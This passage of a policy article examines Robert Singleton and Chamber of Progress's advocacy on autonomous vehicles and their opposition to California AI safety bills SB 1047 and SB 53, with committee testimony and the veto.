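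According to the slides, an autonomous truck could recognise a pedestrian on a highway at night from more than 300 metres away, 11 seconds before the person was visible to the naked eye. This is hard to accept as a general rule. A truck travelling at 60 miles an hour covers about 295 metres in 11 seconds, so by these figures a human driver would see the pedestrian only at the moment of impact, or very nearly. The figures may come from one striking demonstration or from two different ones.

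He also promised that autonomous vehicles would create jobs, with 114,000 if companies built 9 million vehicles over 15 years and 455,000 if they built 36 million. These totals assume that building and servicing every 1,000 vehicles a year would take about 190 workers, so they depend entirely on that ratio and on how many vehicles companies build. They also leave out the people who now drive taxis and trucks for a living. Chamber of Progress had published a very similar forecast, of more than 110,000 jobs, during the SB 915 campaign.

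The most practical part of the presentation was about public transport, where Singleton gave examples that legislators could go and see. Waymo picked up passengers around the clock at Phoenix's airport. In Los Angeles, it offered $3 credits for trips to or from certain rail and bus stops. In Chandler, Arizona, it had joined the city's on-demand transit service in September, so people who booked a ride at busy times might get a driverless car. These examples show that cities can bargain for something in return, though they do not prove that robotaxis reduce traffic or help buses overall. They also conflict somewhat with Singleton's SB 915 letter, which had portrayed cities mainly as an obstacle.

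Opposition has continued since then. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator recalled that the California Teamsters union had in effect called for a ban on Waymo during a House debate. The senator said much of the anxiety was about allowing very large automated trucks on the highways. Safety advocates and insurers had also objected to an unclear plan for federal law to override state rules. Singleton had made a single case for trucks and taxis in his slides, but someone could reasonably accept his evidence on Waymo's taxis and still want to wait for comparable evidence on trucks.

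Some supporters of the technology also want companies to disclose more. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) agrees with him that autonomous vehicles react faster than people and could help older and visually impaired passengers, but it proposes a new federal safety framework built on transparency. If regulators published comparable data from every company, advocates like Singleton would not need to rely so heavily on what Waymo chose to release.

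Chamber of Progress was still arguing for autonomous vehicles in July 2026, when Kovacevich wrote in Streetsblog USA that the country should expand them "thoughtfully" and not "slam the brakes". Kovacevich's byline is little evidence that Singleton has left, since Kovacevich was also the one quoted on SB 915 when Singleton was signing the letters.

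## His part in the opposition to SB 1047 and other state AI bills

Singleton opposed SB 1047 at two Assembly hearings in the summer of 2024, speaking 17 words in total. His colleagues Todd O'Boyle and Jess Miers had argued Chamber of Progress's case in the Senate earlier that year. Singleton made his fullest known comment on AI legislation in August, in support of a different bill.

### What SB 1047 required

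Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to reduce the risk of catastrophes from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. He told the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June 2024, according to a CalMatters transcript, that the bill would apply only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, a threshold that would rise with inflation. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had built a model that powerful yet.

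Developers would have to evaluate such a model before training it and again before releasing it. They would check for a concrete risk that it could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon capable of mass casualties, or cause more than $500 million in harm. They would have to reduce any such risk but would not have to eliminate it. They would also have to be able to shut a model down for as long as they controlled it.

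The bill would also require cloud companies to find out who was buying enough computing power to train a model of this size. It would give legal protection to employees who reported safety problems. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute would give researchers and small companies access to expensive hardware.

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what the safety tests involved. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, said the tests took a matter of weeks for the models then available. He put the cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or at most a few per cent of a $100 million training budget. This is good evidence that developers could afford to test a finished model, but it doesn't show that they could judge a model's dangers before training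 it, which was the requirement opponents found hardest to accept.

### What Singleton said

The main witnesses against the bill on 18 June were Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and a speaker from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego. Daylami said the latest amendments had made the requirements more straightforward, but developers would still be liable for what other people did with their models. The San Diego speaker admitted that the bill would not cover his company's model, but he worried that restricting the largest models would hurt small companies that build on them.

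Other opponents then lined up to state their positions. Singleton gave only his name, affiliation and position: "Robert Singleton with Chamber of Progress, also respectfully opposed." A machine learning engineer two places behind him added that he had used AI to find nurses for nursing homes during the pandemic, so the chair was not enforcing this format very strictly.

He did the same, in almost the same words, at the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, according to the CalMatters Digital Democracy transcript. This time CalChamber sent Laura Bennett, and the other main witness was Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the data company Databricks. Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using overseas open-source models within a year, probably Chinese ones. He wanted the state to fund research into better tests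 first. The privacy committee passed the bill 8–0, and the Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1.

Singleton may have done more out of public view. Chamber of Progress later wrote that it had raised concerns with legislators "throughout the amendment process". As its California policy director, he would have been an obvious person to do so, but his part in those talks is not on record.

He said more about AB 2355, Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo's bill requiring political advertisements to disclose AI-generated media. When Chamber of Progress (2024) endorsed it on 8 August, Singleton said it had "the makings of model AI legislation" for other states. He said candidates were finding creative ways to reach voters with AI, but voters also needed protection from misinformation. Disclosure would let campaigns use the technology while telling people what they were seeing.

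The endorsement fits the association's view that laws should deal with particular uses of AI. It was an easy position to take, since the duty fell on the political committees behind the advertisements and put very little burden on the association's corporate partners. Governor Newsom signed AB 2355 that September.

### The association's case and Wiener's replies

Months before Singleton spoke, O'Boyle had set out the association's objections to SB 1047 in a signed letter that Chamber of Progress (2024) sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March. He praised CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill, beginning with its focus on companies that build models. He argued that if someone used AI to do harm, the law should pursue that person or the dangerous application.

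Bennett made a similar argument in July, comparing the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. Wiener replied that the law punishes reckless drivers and also makes manufacturers design cars safely. His answer is persuasive for the harms the bill covered. Prosecuting someone after a biological attack does nothing for the victims, and a person planning one may not care about the penalty.

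O'Boyle also argued that the bill's requirements were impossible to meet. He said developers would have to establish that a model was safe before training it, when nobody knew what it would be able to do, and consider dangers that appeared only after outside experts had modified it. He called this "speculative fiction about imagined threats" and said the bill seemed intended to halt development altogether.

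Some of this was out of date by the time Singleton registered his opposition. Wiener had accepted amendments clarifying that developers did not have to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled. If someone else modified a model beyond a certain point, the original developer would no longer be responsible for it. Wiener also pointed out that the largest laboratories had promised to evaluate their models for safety, most recently at a summit in Seoul. He still wanted a law because nobody knew who would run those companies in five years, or how much pressure they would face to make a profit.

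Wiener told the privacy committee that the real objection was probably liability. A company can sincerely promise to run tests and still not want a court to decide whether it ran them properly. He stressed that he had rejected calls for a government licence and for strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm even if they had acted reasonably. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, whereas anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue under ordinary law. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those other lawsuits, Wiener said no, so the new liability, though narrow as he claimed, would add to what developers already faced.

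Chamber of Progress emphasized the threat of prison. Its issue page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, noted that developers would certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. It suggested that a developer could face charges for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. Wiener had the stronger argument on this point, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. The page also claimed that the bill would restrict computer code in violation of the First Amendment, but no court considered that claim because the bill did not become law.

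Miers presented the association's remaining argument, that the bill favoured large companies, to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April. The CalMatters transcript spells her name "Meyers" and identifies her as the association's senior counsel. She said the bill put heavier duties on companies building new models than on those adapting existing ones, which would protect the companies already in the market. Wiener answered that the association's members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber, and he found it odd that the largest companies were complaining that a bill would help them.

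The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, took the argument more seriously and asked Miers to explain it. She said computing power was improving so quickly that startups might reach the bill's threshold within a couple of years. Umberg called this "a legitimate concern" and invited her to send him wording to fix it. Wiener said he did not accept the premise and would not promise to amend the bill on that basis.

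The association's funding does not settle whether Miers was right. Her distinction between new and adapted models was weaker than it sounded, because Google would have had the same duties as a startup whenever it trained a new model. The $100 million minimum that Wiener described in June also addressed much of her concern about cheaper computing, since a startup that could train a powerful model for less would be exempt. But a newcomer that spent $100 million would still find the paperwork harder to afford than Google.

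Chamber of Progress was among the first formal opponents of SB 1047. Umberg said in April that he had received only two letters against the bill, along with "a bazillion phone calls". The letters were probably from Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry groups, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047*, names as the opponents. The committee passed the bill 9–0. Wiener told the next committee that he had since made changes agreed with Umberg (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2024).

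### "Theoretical" harms and the veto

By July the opposition had grown well beyond the trade associations. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but SB 1047 was not one of them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said he had not expected such a large campaign against it. Legislators amended the bill substantially in August, but House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that it still had serious problems.

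In a letter of 28 August asking for a veto, Chamber of Progress and its allies wrote that mass-casualty weapons and the other critical harms covered by the bill were "theoretical", while the damage to California's economy would be "all too real". The association did not quote Singleton in its announcement of the letter.

The contrast was unfair because the bill had not passed, so the economic damage was also a prediction. In 2024 both sides agreed that the danger lay in the future. Ari Kagan, who testified for the bill in June, said current models did not pose these risks but the next generation might. In its *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025), CalChamber still said the threats did not appear imminent.

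The word "theoretical" soon became harder to defend. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That November it reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic reported no mass casualties in either case, nor anything close to $500 million in damage. The letter's signers could fairly say that the catastrophes in the bill had not happened, and that the hackers were the kind of people O'Boyle wanted the law to pursue. But California cannot easily prosecute hackers under a foreign government's protection, which makes safeguards in the model more important.

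Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles O'Boyle's argument about applications, but the first is an argument for covering more models, which the association had never asked for. Members of Congress, investors and researchers also urged a veto, so it is impossible to tell how much difference Chamber of Progress made, let alone Singleton.

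### SB 53 and the bills of 2026

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. The bill would require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Like SB 1047, it would also protect employees who raised concerns. In a California Senate press release, Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley said the bill built on companies' voluntary commitments and would help the public see signs of danger in time.

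Amendments made the bill milder still, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped local governments from writing their own rules for frontier models. They also let developers keep risk assessments of models used internally private if they gave the state confidential summaries.

Anthropic supported SB 53, but Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. Chamber of Progress's usual allies, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The bill had dropped much of what O'Boyle criticised in 2024, and it did not require developers to prove a model safe before training or to build in a way of shutting it down. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The committee named Chamber of Progress as an opponent but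 did not mention Singleton, and whether he worked on the bill is not on record.

Legislators then turned to companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. A 2025 law, SB 243, already required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, remind children that they were talking to an AI and keep sexually explicit material from them. In 2026 legislators proposed further protections for children, including a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that passed the Senate 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The same committee's *AB 2023* (2026) describes another, introduced by Buffy Wicks, who had written the news payments bill. Singleton has no known role in either bill.

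CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed a separate bill to strengthen SB 243. They called it premature and said it would interact badly with people's right to sue under the existing law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not name Chamber of Progress or Singleton in its summary of the opposition.

CalChamber (2026) was also opposing disclosure and liability rules for AI in health care, and a bill on utilities' automated systems, including some used in emergencies. Unlike SB 1047, these bills dealt with specific uses of AI, as O'Boyle had said regulation should. In 2024, CalChamber had joined him in objecting to rules for developers. It now also objected to rules for specific uses, which it considered unworkable or too burdensome.
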